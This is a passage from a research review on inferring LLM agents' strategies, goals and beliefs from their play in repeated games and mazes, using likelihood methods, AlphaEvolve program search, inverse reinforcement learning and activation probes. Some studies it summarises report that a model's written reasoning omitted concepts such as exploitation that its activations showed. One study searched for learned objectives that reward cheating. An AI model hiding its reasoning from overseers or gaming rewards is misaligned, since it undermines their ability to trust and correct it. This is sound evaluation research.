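Neither SFEM nor a trained classifier can find a strategy that the researcher left off the list. The four strategies that Huynh and colleagues used, for example, do not include grim trigger. Suppose an agent follows grim trigger perfectly against the opponent from the six-round example. It plays C C C D D D, exactly the moves that win-stay-lose-shift prescribes. If the likelihood method has only those four strategies to choose from, with β at 0.9 and equal starting probabilities, it gives win-stay-lose-shift a probability of 0.985.

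The answer is wrong but easily passes a 0.9 cut-off. A high probability shows only that one strategy fits much better than the others on the list. The two strategies differ after both players defect in the same round, when win-stay-lose-shift returns to cooperation while grim trigger keeps defecting. Telling them apart would require the opponent to defect again while the agent was still defecting.

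A longer list reduces this risk but makes it more likely that several strategies will fit the same short history. Anwar and Georgalos kept to six for this reason, although the study they modelled theirs on had used 24. The choice of list can change the conclusion. For one part of Dal Bó and Fréchette's data, an analysis limited to strategies that don't deliberately randomise assigned 55% of the players to tit-for-tat. The economist Yves Breitmoser allowed random choices and assigned 90% to a single "semi-grim" strategy. After a round in which only one player defected, this strategy cooperates with the same probability whichever player it was.

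Han and colleagues also tried a description that needs no list. Let *p*CD be the probability that an agent cooperates after it cooperated and its partner defected, and define *p*CC, *p*DC and *p*DD in the same way. Then

reciprocity = ½ [(*p*CC + *p*DC) − (*p*CD + *p*DD)]

persistence = ½ [(*p*CC + *p*CD) − (*p*DC + *p*DD)].

Reciprocity measures how much the agent responds to its partner's last move, and persistence measures how much it repeats its own. Tit-for-tat has a reciprocity of 1 and a persistence of 0. All five models had higher persistence than reciprocity, and Qwen's reciprocity was negative. None of the four listed strategies has any persistence, so the list does not fully describe how the models played.

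Part of the persistence may come from combining different games. If an agent always cooperates in half of its games and always defects in the other half, its combined record has a persistence of 1, even though it never looks at its own last move. Qwen's cooperation rate differed by 68 to 91 percentage points between the two personalities, so calculating persistence separately for each personality is safest.

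### Testing the method on players with known strategies

Researchers can study strategies in this game by asking players for them directly or by inferring them from the players' choices (Romero and Rosokha, 2023). Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the second approach by having people specify their strategies and checking whether statistical methods could recover them from round-by-round choices. The methods did so fairly well under some conditions.

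With software agents, a tester can write players that follow known strategies, give them a realistic error rate, and check whether the method identifies their strategies. The tester can calculate the results exactly for the six-round example. The opponent again plays C C D C C C, β is 0.9, and the method picks whichever of three strategies has the highest likelihood.

| True strategy | Picks tit-for-tat | Picks always cooperate | Picks grim trigger | Tie between tit-for-tat and grim trigger |
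|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 72.9% | 9.9% | 1.0% | 16.2% |
| Always cooperate | 8.1% | 89.1% | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| Grim trigger | 0.9% | 1.9% | 81.0% | 16.2% |

The method recovers tit-for-tat less than three quarters of the time, even though the true strategy is on the list and the tester knows β. One mistake in round 4 makes a tit-for-tat player look like one that always cooperates. If the opponent never defected, three strategies would tie in every row. Running this check before the experiment can show the tester how many rounds and opponent defections the real games will need.

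The artificial games should resemble the real ones in length, error rate and the opponents' behaviour. Replaying an opponent's recorded moves is a reasonable start, but an opponent that adapts would have reacted differently if the agent had moved differently, so the tester has to simulate it too.

The check should also include players whose strategies are not on the list, such as a grim-trigger player when the list has only Huynh and colleagues' four. This shows which wrong label such a player would receive, and with how much confidence. Han and colleagues' classifier was right 98.5% of the time on artificial games like those in its training data and 93.6% of the time on games with a noise level that was not in that data. These figures measure how well it recognises the four strategies, but not how it labels players who use a fifth.

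Finally, the tester can simulate games using the estimated strategies and compare them with the real agent's games, for instance on how often each player returns to cooperation after both have defected. If the real agent does so half the time and the simulated players almost never do, the list is missing an important strategy. The tester can then add a candidate that would explain the difference, or have a computer search for a rule without starting from a fixed list.

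## Searching for a strategy as a short computer program

A computer can search for a strategy without a fixed list of candidates by writing new rules and testing each one on the recorded moves. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) did this for repeated rock-paper-scissors using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and revises programs and an automatic scorer selects which to keep. Each program is a candidate account of how a player chooses the next move, and a researcher can read it line by line.

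### Rock-paper-scissors against predictable bots

A win scored 3 points, a tie 0, and a loss −1. At the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, both choose each move with probability one third. A player who does this can't be exploited, but can't exploit anyone else either.

The opponents were 15 bots with exploitable habits. Seven followed a fixed rule in 90% of rounds, such as cycling from rock to paper to scissors. The other eight looked for patterns in the player's moves, predicted the player's next move and played the move that beats it. Each game lasted 300 rounds.

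The human data came from an earlier experiment by Brockbank and Vul, in which 411 people made 129,087 choices. In late 2025, Wang and colleagues had GPT 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B play each bot 20 times, which gave 90,000 choices per model.

GPT 5.1 and the two Gemini models won more often than people. These models found the bots' patterns sooner, although people eventually reached a similar win rate. GPT OSS 120B won less often as its games went on. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complex of the seven rule-following bots.

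Before every move, the models received a written record of all earlier rounds and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. People saw the result of each round and then had to remember it. Some of the difference in play between models and people may therefore come from the models having a complete record.

### How AlphaEvolve writes and tests programs

Each candidate program is a Python function. After every round, it receives the player's move, the opponent's move, the reward and its own memory. It returns an updated memory and a probability for each next move. The first program ignores its inputs and gives every move a probability of one third.

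The search has two loops. In the outer loop, AlphaEvolve shows a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, an existing program and several earlier ones with their scores, and prompts it for structural changes that would raise the score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes this as an evolutionary process in which the system keeps a population of programs, mutates some of the better ones, and bases the next round on the highest-scoring offspring. In the inner loop, an optimiser adjusts up to ten numbers in each program, such as its learning rate, to make the recorded moves as probable as possible.

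*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler method, which was to show language models the moves of rock-paper-scissors players with known strategies and ask which strategy produced them. Lengthening the record from 100 to 1,000 rounds did not improve the models' answers and often made them worse. A likelihood calculation over the same closed list of strategies identified every player's strategy. AlphaEvolve avoids this weakness because the language model only suggests programs, and a calculation scores them.

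### Trading fit against simplicity

The score for fit is the normalised likelihood. If *p*ₜ is the probability that the program gave to the move the player actually made in round *t*, then over *n* rounds

*L* = exp[(1/*n*) Σₜ ln *p*ₜ].

*L* is the geometric mean of the probabilities a program gives to the actual moves, and the Nash program always scores one third. If a program gives the actual moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, their ordinary average is 0.53 but *L* is 0.38, because a confident mistake lowers a geometric mean more than an ordinary average. To cross-validate the score, Wang and colleagues fitted the program's adjustable numbers on half of the games, scored the program on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

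A program can gain a little fit by adding special cases until nobody can understand it. The search therefore also rewards a low Halstead effort, a rough measure from software engineering of how hard code is to write and understand. It counts operators, such as + and =, and operands, the quantities they act on. With η₁ different operators and η₂ different operands, used *N*₁ and *N*₂ times in total,

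volume *V* = (*N*₁ + *N*₂) log₂(η₁ + η₂)

difficulty *D* = (η₁/2) × (*N*₂/η₂)

effort *E* = *D* × *V*.

For example, the line *q* = *q* + *a* × (*r* − *q*) moves an estimate *q* part of the way towards the latest reward *r*. Not counting the brackets, it has four operators, each used once, and three operands, used five times in total, so its effort is about 84. The line *q* = *r*, which keeps only the latest reward, has an effort of 2.4.

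No single program is best on both measures. A program is on the Pareto frontier if no other program beats it on one measure and at least matches it on the other. From this frontier, Wang and colleagues picked the simplest program whose likelihood was within 0.005 of the best.

| Program (invented example) | Normalised likelihood | Halstead effort | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.440 | 4,000 | Yes |
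| B | 0.478 | 15,000 | Yes |
| C | 0.470 | 22,000 | No, B is better on both |
| D | 0.481 | 40,000 | Yes |
| E | 0.482 | 90,000 | Yes |

Here the rule picks B. With a tolerance of 0.002 it would pick D, which might contain an idea that B lacks, so any conclusion about a program's structure depends partly on the tolerance. The rule also doesn't guarantee the shortest possible code. For example, the published program for GPT 5.1 contains a function it never calls.

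Wang and colleagues ran the search on half of the games and used the other half to pick the final program. This left no unused games for testing that program, so their scores are slightly inflated.

### How well the programs predict

The researchers compared AlphaEvolve's best-fitting programs with three other models. The first was the Nash equilibrium. The second was their own extension of a learning model from behavioural economics, which keeps separate preferences for every possible history of the last two rounds. The third was a small recurrent neural network, which can learn many kinds of sequence but is hard to interpret.

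The economic model, the neural network and AlphaEvolve's programs all predicted far better than Nash equilibrium, and AlphaEvolve's programs beat the economic model on all five sets of games. The programs predicted people and GPT OSS 120B as well as the neural network did, and predicted the other three players better, perhaps because the network overfitted. The network had only 8 or 16 hidden units per layer, so the players may be more predictable than its score suggests.

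Even a good program left much unexplained. The selected program for Gemini 2.5 Flash had a normalised likelihood of 0.491. When Wang and colleagues multiplied all the payoffs by ten, which should not matter in standard game theory, it scored 0.462 on the new games. They consider this a relatively minor decline, but it is almost six times the tolerance they used to choose between programs. (Scores from different sets of games are not strictly comparable.)

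### What the selected programs contain

All five selected programs learn how much each move tends to earn and predict the opponent's next move from its earlier moves. They differ most clearly in what they record about the opponent.

| Player | What the program records about the opponent | Size of the record | Learns from moves not chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | How often it plays each move | 3 | No |
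| GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move | 3 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | How often each move follows its previous move | 3 × 3 | Yes |
| GPT 5.1 | How often each move follows its previous two moves | 3 × 3 × 3 | Yes |

The bot that goes from rock to paper to scissors shows why this could matter. Over a long game it plays each move about a third of the time, so counting its moves doesn't reveal the pattern. Counting which move follows which shows that paper usually comes after rock, and a player who knows this can win about 90% of rounds. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT 5.1 and the Gemini models won more because they maintained more complex models of their opponents. In their summary for general readers, they call this explanation only "likely".

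The code gives two reasons for caution. First, the human program is less limited than the table suggests. It weights recent moves more heavily, and at the maximum weight its three numbers record only the opponent's last move. The program uses those numbers and the player's own last move to look up what each choice has earned, so it can learn a different reply to each previous move. Only the fitted weight shows how far it does so.

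Second, the programs differ in other ways that could affect how fast a player learns. After each round, the four models' programs, unlike the human program, also revise the values of the moves the player did not choose. This could help a player find a pattern sooner, even with a simple record of the opponent. A researcher could separate the two explanations by removing one feature at a time from a program and measuring how much the fit drops.

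### Predicting one player with another player's program

Wang and colleagues also tested each selected program on every other player's games. They refitted the program's adjustable numbers each time, to test whether its structure also fits other players. The scores form a matrix with a row for each player's games and a column for each program. They are comparable only within a row, because some players are easier to predict than others.

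The programs for GPT 5.1 and the two Gemini models were nearly interchangeable. The reported differences from the best-fitting program were 0 on Gemini 2.5 Pro's games, 0.005 on Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 0.017 on GPT 5.1's. The first two are within the researchers' tolerance. GPT OSS 120B's program predicted the other players poorly.

The human program predicted the language models significantly worse than their own programs did, and the models' programs likewise predicted people worse than the human program did. This is better evidence that people and models differ than the contents of any one program, because the researcher doesn't have to interpret the code. It also suggests that the human program is not a smaller version of the others, since a larger program that contained it as a special case should have predicted people about as well. For example, the human program fits its own values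 for a win, a loss and a tie, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's program uses the actual points. The matrix can't show whether such differences come from the players or from the written record that only the models had.

### Recovering programs that researchers already know

Wang and colleagues describe their programs as hypotheses about how the players decide. They checked that the programs reproduce the players' win rates, but this is a weak test of the rule, because overall statistics can match even when the strategy is wrong. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, language models had to name the strategies of the players they studied and continue their games. The models named the wrong strategy in 282 cases, and in 41.8% of these the mix of moves they produced was still within two percentage points of the right one.

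A stronger test uses players whose programs the researchers already have. Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues (2026), in *RevengeBench*, hid 75 game-playing programs and asked twelve language models to reconstruct them from their behaviour. They measured the average distance between the actions of the reconstruction and those of the hidden program, on a scale from 0 to 1. If *D*₀ is the distance for a simple starting program and *D*min the smallest distance the model reached in any round of revision, the share of the distance it closed is

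Δ = 1 − *D*min/*D*₀.

The best model closed 72% of the gap on average, and the weakest 34%. Letting the models design opponents to provoke informative behaviour helped in 16 of 20 combinations of model and game, though mainly the stronger models benefited. Rahmani and colleagues point out that even a program that matches the original's behaviour perfectly may be a different program.

LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers to puzzles in which the solver has to work out a hidden rule from examples of coloured grids. A language model edited the program for the correct rule, and the researchers kept an edited version only if it produced the solver's wrong answer. They found such a program for 49% of the human errors and for between 51% and 63% of the errors of two reasoning models, depending on the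 model and its reasoning effort.

They then planted 148 errors of their own. Allowed up to three edits, the method reproduced all but one of the wrong answers, though it found the exact program behind them only about two thirds of the time. In one puzzle, the rule was to expand single cells into squares of a new colour, and the wrong answer left the centre in its old colour. A program that recolours only the background produces this answer, and so does one that omits the step of filling in the square. A game of 300 rounds can rule out more candidate programs than a single answer can.

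The search can also find invalid programs that fit well. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, searched for programs that predict people's choices in three psychological tasks. They scored the programs by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, with lower scores being better. In one planning task, removing both their validity check and their step for pruning parameters improved the average score from 221 to 158. But 2.5% of the accepted programs then used the choice they were supposed to predict, and 17.8% gave different answers to the same input. Wang and colleagues' template makes it harder for a program to look ahead, because each program receives only the round just played and its own memory.

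### Where the ideas in a program come from

A search without a fixed list still depends on what its language model tends to write. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that such a search "inherits biases from its training data". Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on theories made for people, but their published prompt addresses the language model as an expert in behavioural game theory and asks it for "candidate models of human behavior".

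The researchers checked whether the main ideas were flukes by examining the Pareto frontiers of programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the well-fitting programs predicted the opponent's moves, and nearly all learned the values of moves. This shows that the search repeatedly finds the same ideas, but Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the programs and summarised them for the check, so the repetition may reflect that model's bias towards these ideas. A second search with another developer's model and a neutral prompt would be more informative.

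The starting program also affects the result. In Kwon and colleagues' planning task, searches ended with an average score of about 221 when they began with an established psychological model and 241 when they began with a nearly empty program. In their learning task, starting with the nearly empty program worked better. AlphaEvolve began with the Nash program, so it may have missed structures that would have been easy to find from another starting point.

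### Averages and individuals

Wang and colleagues fitted one set of numbers to all the people together, because most had played only one game. The human program therefore describes average play and may not fit any one person. The researchers expect expert players to model their opponents in more sophisticated ways. A fairer comparison would let different people follow different programs and estimate how common each program is, as economists do with listed strategies.

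LeGris and colleagues avoid this averaging by finding programs for single answers, which lets them look for patterns across many errors. The programs for GPT-OSS-120B's errors were 29% shorter than comparison programs for correct answers at low reasoning effort, and 19% shorter at high effort. The model apparently used simpler rules when it reasoned less. However, the method can replace lines in the correct program but not add any, so it probably misses errors that make a rule more complicated.

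A researcher can also keep several programs for the same agent. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write many programs that might explain an agent's actions so far. Their method weights these programs by likelihood, as with the listed strategies in the prisoner's dilemma, and combines the predictions of the most probable ones to predict the next action. They applied it to scripted agents, people and language-model agents doing chores in a simulated house, and it was up to 50% more accurate than competing methods. The programs that remain probable also give a tester a list of explanations that the record has not yet ruled out.

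## What actions do not reveal about goals and internal processing

AlphaEvolve's program for GPT 5.1 counts which move the opponent makes after each pair of earlier moves, and uses the counts to predict what GPT 5.1 will play. Someone who reads the program might draw three conclusions:

- GPT 5.1 follows this rule, so the rule will predict its moves in new games.
- GPT 5.1 pursues the goal of scoring points, so it would play differently if losing earned the points.
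- GPT 5.1 computes its moves this way, so its activations, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text, contain something like the table of counts.

We can test the rule's predictions against more recorded games, but we can't establish the agent's goal or computation from them without further assumptions. Agents with different goals or inner workings can make exactly the same moves.

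### Working backwards from choices to rewards

Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses the reverse problem of inferring the reward that an observed behaviour maximises.

Suppose an agent in state *s* takes action *a* and moves to state *s*′ with probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*). Each state brings a reward *R*(*s*), and later rewards count for somewhat less than earlier ones. Let *V*(*s*) be the total reward the agent can expect from state *s* onwards if it keeps to its policy π. The policy is optimal if no other action ever leads to better states on average:

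Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, π(*s*)) *V*(*s*′) ≥ Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′) for every state *s* and action *a*,

where both sums run over the possible next states *s*′. Any reward function that satisfies these inequalities explains the behaviour. Unfortunately, a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because every policy is optimal for an agent that has nothing to gain. Ng and Russell therefore needed a further rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. They preferred one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

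Real agents also make mistakes, and a single mistake can break the inequalities. Most later methods assume noisy rationality instead, which means that better actions are more likely but not certain:

P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*′)).

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action *a*, and the sum runs over all available actions *a*′. The constant β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. The agent chooses at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best action when β is very high.

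Suppose a shopping agent has to choose between a comfortable pair of headphones and a cheap pair, and takes the comfortable pair in 80 of 100 runs (an invented example). The formula then gives

β × (*Q*comfortable − *Q*cheap) = ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39.

The runs determine only the product of β and the difference in value between the two pairs, which is 1.39. If β is 1, the agent values the comfortable pair 1.39 units more, and if β is 10, only 0.139 units more. If β is −1, the agent values the cheap pair more but tends to choose the option it values less. Researchers usually rule this out by assuming that β is positive, which the data cannot confirm.

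### Three agents that always act alike

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) established a general result about this difficulty in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees only π and has to infer both *R* and *p*. Three agents that always buy the comfortable headphones illustrate the problem.

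| Agent | Reward for the comfortable pair | Reward for the cheap pair | How it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Hard-wired habit | 0 | 0 | Takes the comfortable pair whatever the rewards are |

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so watching it for longer adds nothing. Even so, every possible reward function is compatible with the agent's behaviour if the observer can assume any planner.

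Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the habit or anti-rational explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them. A few lines added to the shortest such program for any pair that produces policy π can run the planner on the reward to obtain π, and a few more can represent π as a habit with zero reward. The habit explanation is therefore never much longer than the simplest explanation of any kind. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so the anti-rational explanation is about as short as the rational one.

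The argument about signs is hard to refute, although it assumes a programming language in which changing a sign takes little code. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider reasonable is much longer than the simplest ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. This second claim is a conjecture based on the many biases that a full description of a person would have to include, and it may not hold for an agent with a simple goal and few systematic errors.

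A tester who only wants to predict the agent doesn't need to know whether it is rational or anti-rational. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, points out that two theories with identical predictions are interchangeable for this purpose. The difference matters once somebody acts on the inferred goal or changes the agent. If a developer corrected the anti-rational agent's planner, that agent would start buying the cheap pair, but the same correction would not change the rational agent.

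### What can narrow down the goal

An observer has to add assumptions about the planner or reward that observation alone cannot supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Noisy rationality is one, but it works badly when errors are systematic. For example, an agent that always overlooks shipping costs will seem to like paying them. Other researchers have specified particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and estimated them together with the preferences.

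Testers can assign an AI agent its goal, which they can rarely do with a person. Suppose a tester runs each of the three agents twice, telling it once that the user wants the cheap pair and once that the user wants the comfortable pair. If the instruction sets the reward, the rational agent buys the pair the user wants each time, the anti-rational agent buys the other pair each time, and the habitual agent buys the comfortable pair both times.

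This test doesn't require an assumption about the agent's planner, but it does assume that the agent adopts the goal in the instruction. An agent that ignores the instruction and pursues a fixed goal would look like the habitual agent. In Han and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, some models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, so testers can't assume that a description in a prompt becomes the agent's goal. Testers can narrow the list of possible goals further by using situations in which two likely goals favour different actions, but this only rules out goals that someone has thought of.

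### Inferring the values of a language-model agent

Researchers have only begun to apply inverse reinforcement learning to language models. *IR³* (2026) uses it to reconstruct the objective a model has implicitly learned in training and look for features of that objective that reward cheating. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) doubted that the method's assumptions hold for language-model agents and looked for signs of goals in the agents' activations instead.

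Several of the same researchers then combined the two approaches. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b move through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. For each state of the maze, the researchers averaged the model's activations and used a weighted sum of these averages as the state's value. They fitted the weights so that the noisy-rational formula, with β set to 1, made the model's actual moves as probable as possible.

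On states left out of the fitting, the inferred values predicted 45.2% of the moves the model made after reasoning. The figure was 29.2% when the model had to move without reasoning, and guessing among the four directions would give 25%. Values that miss more than half of the moves are weak evidence of what the agent wants. The same method recovered the structure of a perfect planner's moves much better, so it can work when the moves follow a consistent goal. The model may have had no consistent goal, or its values may not fit a weighted sum that looks only one step ahead, so Okcu and colleagues describe the result as an inferred preference structure and not as the model's true values.

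### Information that the models did not use

A poor move can come from a wrong belief about the situation or from a failure to act on a correct one. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried to separate these causes in Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played simple two-action games, a version of poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. The researchers trained probes, small statistical models that use the player's activations to predict facts about the game, such as how often the opponent chooses each action. They call these predictions the model's internal beliefs, meaning information that a probe can extract.

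In the two-action games, they compared the model's choice with the best response to this belief. If *b*(*a*′) is the decoded probability that the opponent plays *a*′, and *u*(*a*, *a*′) is what the player then earns from action *a*, the best response is the action that maximises

Σ *b*(*a*′) *u*(*a*, *a*′).

In an invented example, action A earns 8 points if the opponent chooses A and 1 if the opponent chooses B, while action B earns 4 and 6 respectively. A player who believes the opponent will choose A with probability 0.7 can expect 5.9 points from A and 4.6 from B, and should choose A. A player who believes the probability is 0.4 should choose B.

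Playing the best response to the decoded belief would have raised the expected payoff in about 95% of games. That figure can make the effect seem larger than it is, because it counts any gain, however small, and a model that gives the worse action even a slight probability can gain a little. But Llama's losses were large: its play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play, and best responses to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap. The result also held when the researchers counted only each model's most likely action.

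These numbers show that the models played badly, but are weaker evidence that the models ignored their beliefs. The researchers drew the payoffs at random between 0 and 10. If the draws were independent, then in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does, and a player can find it without any belief about the opponent. In the researchers' sample prompt, for instance, action B earns more against both of the opponent's actions. Part of the loss must therefore come from failing to compare the payoffs.

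The probes may also have computed some of the information themselves rather than read it from the model's activations. Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar predictor on the raw record of the game, without any activations. It did clearly worse than the probes on other hidden facts, but came close on the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of past moves. The payoff comparison uses the opponent's strategy. The researchers reply that their conclusion doesn't depend on how the model represents the information, since it was available when the model chose and would have supported better play. That is a fair defence of the claim that the models failed to use available information, but not of the claim that they held a belief and acted against it.

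Other tests help explain the poor play. Llama often gave the best response a probability above 0.9 when it was labelled A, but a much lower one when it was labelled B. Changing the labels showed that this preference follows the letter, not the position in the list. When the researchers pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent, the models' play in the two-action games moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' play considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs.

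The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, so the results may not apply to agents that think before they act. The researchers had no access to the activations of the newer GPT-5.4 mini, so they compared its play with its stated beliefs. The gap largely closed in games with two actions and reopened in games with three.

Okcu and colleagues measured how reasoning affected the belief-action gap, which is the value of the best move under the decoded belief minus the value of the move the model made. Since a maze has no table of payoffs, they used values inferred from the model's moves. The average gap fell from 0.467 without reasoning to 0.268 after it. The probe's accuracy in decoding the agent's exact location on new states also fell, from 34.8% to 13.1%, so the smaller gap did not come from more accurate decoding of the maze. However, the researchers fitted separate values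 for the two conditions, and these predicted the model's moves better after reasoning than without it, so some of the fall in the gap may reflect the better fit.

### Beliefs that change during reasoning

In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) studied how a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model reasoned about the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The model played 50 games of thirty rounds against each of five fixed opponents and saw only the last ten rounds each time. After every sentence of its reasoning, the researchers cut it off and recorded the probabilities the model gave to each type of opponent and to each move.

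| Opponent | Correctly identified before reasoning | After reasoning | Probability of the optimal move before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2% | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defect | 91% | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49% | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

The model usually defected against the random opponent, which is optimal, but it rarely recognised that the opponent was random. It defected because that is its usual response to uncertainty. A tester who saw only the moves might have concluded that the model understood its opponent.

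Against tit-for-tat, the same habit hurt the model's performance. In 94.6% of the rounds in which the model ended up misidentifying its opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning. It also rarely reconsidered a wrong belief once it had settled. Not all of these were reasoning errors, because after ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects, and the model could no longer see the earlier rounds.

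The belief tended to change before the move did, and this pattern was clearer for opponents that were easy to identify. This fits the idea that the belief guides the move, but a third process could drive both and affect the belief sooner. The researchers therefore say that such representations guide the decision but are not its only cause. In the maze, by contrast, when the model's preferred move changed, the correctness of its reports about its surroundings changed in only 2.1% of cases.

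### How far to trust an agent's stated reasons

If an agent reasons in writing, a tester may be able to read why it acted instead of inferring it. Okcu and colleagues found that the written reasoning does affect the action. They attached the model's reasoning from one decision to the prompt of another and forced an answer. The move that matched the borrowed reasoning received an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, while the model's original move for that prompt received 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence that declared the second-choice move correct often changed the answer too. It did so in 62.5% of cases even when the model had given its eventual move a probability of at least 0.95, while a neutral sentence changed the answer in 9.6% of all cases.

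The written reasoning can still mislead a reader about when the agent decided. In all but one of the 753 decisions where the agent explicitly chose a move in its text, its forced answers had already stopped changing, typically 523 tokens earlier. The agent kept weighing options in writing after its preference had settled. In three other cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

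A model's written reasoning may also be incomplete. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used a readout that estimates which words a model's activations are preparing it to output. In one game, "exploit" and related words appeared in the readout 605 tokens before the model wrote any of them. In 73.9% of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in the readout but never in the written reasoning. The same was true of words about punishment in 70.6% of rounds. These rates probably overstate how much the model left out. The readout lists twenty candidate words at every position in a long text, so a word has many chances to appear, and the researchers did not test whether removing the concepts would change the model's moves.

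Direct questions are no more dependable. Sobotka and colleagues asked their models about five hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, and the probes were more accurate than the models' answers on four of them. A tester can therefore treat a stated reason as a hypothesis. If an agent says it chose the headphones for comfort, the tester can change the comfort rating and see whether the choice changes.

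### The dispute between behavioural and internal methods

In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) argues that better behavioural tests cannot solve the underlying problem. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test of whether their conversation passes for human. In Konigsberg's view, AI researchers have since treated correct outputs as evidence of reasoning or understanding without investigating how systems produce them. He compares this to behaviourism, the school of psychology that accepted only observable behaviour as evidence until the cognitive revolution of the late 1950s.

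The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up its replies in a table listing a sensible reply to every possible conversation. The machine would behave like an intelligent speaker without doing any reasoning. If two systems give the same output for every input, no behavioural test can distinguish them.

In principle, an agent could pass any finite test by looking up memorised answers in a table, but whether this is physically possible depends on the size of the test. A player with a fixed strategy for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma needs only 1,023 table entries, one for each sequence of moves the opponent could have made so far. For 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the table would need more than 10¹⁴² entries, which no physical machine could store. Memorised answers could therefore plausibly explain success in short or published tests, but they can't explain flexible play in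 long, varied ones. Even when memorisation is ruled out, testers can't tell which of two compact methods an agent uses if both give the same answers, such as two ways of sorting a list, unless the methods differ in something else the testers can observe, such as the time they take.

Konigsberg's objection is strongest against claims that a system understands or reasons. It is weaker against a tester who claims only that a rule predicts an agent's choices, because that claim doesn't cover how the agent computes them. He also accepts that behavioural evidence is still indispensable.

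Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that researchers can't interpret activations without studying behaviour. Suppose a probe finds a pattern in the activations whenever a model treats a statement as true. The pattern could be a belief, or it could be what philosophers call acceptance, which means relying on a statement for some purpose without believing it. For example, a lawyer may accept a client's innocence in court while privately doubting it. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across settings, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the evidence and the stakes and observe what the agent does.

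They borrow two examples from an influential 2017 article on neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues. The first is that nobody could work out from an ostrich feather alone that flight exists. The second concerns researchers studying weakly electric fish, who had long applied electrical signals to the fish's whole body at once. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly resemble communication, whereas prey produces small, local ones. When they applied local signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

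The argument about belief and acceptance is convincing, because a probe learns whatever labels the researcher provides and can't show that they are right. Some early probes for truth, for example, failed on sentences containing "not". The examples show that behaviour helps researchers decide what to look for inside a system. Friedman and Duede also maintain that behaviour should be the larger part of the explanation, but the examples don't show this. A researcher could equally run the probe while changing the stakes, and learn from both the behaviour and the probe's output.

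Cherep and colleagues reply that the two kinds of method work at different levels. Behavioural tests describe patterns in how an agent interacts with its surroundings, and interpretability research investigates how the model produces them. They cite the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the physical machinery that carries it out. In their view, studies of internals can support strong claims about causes within a system, but researchers find it hard to turn those claims into descriptions that hold across environments.

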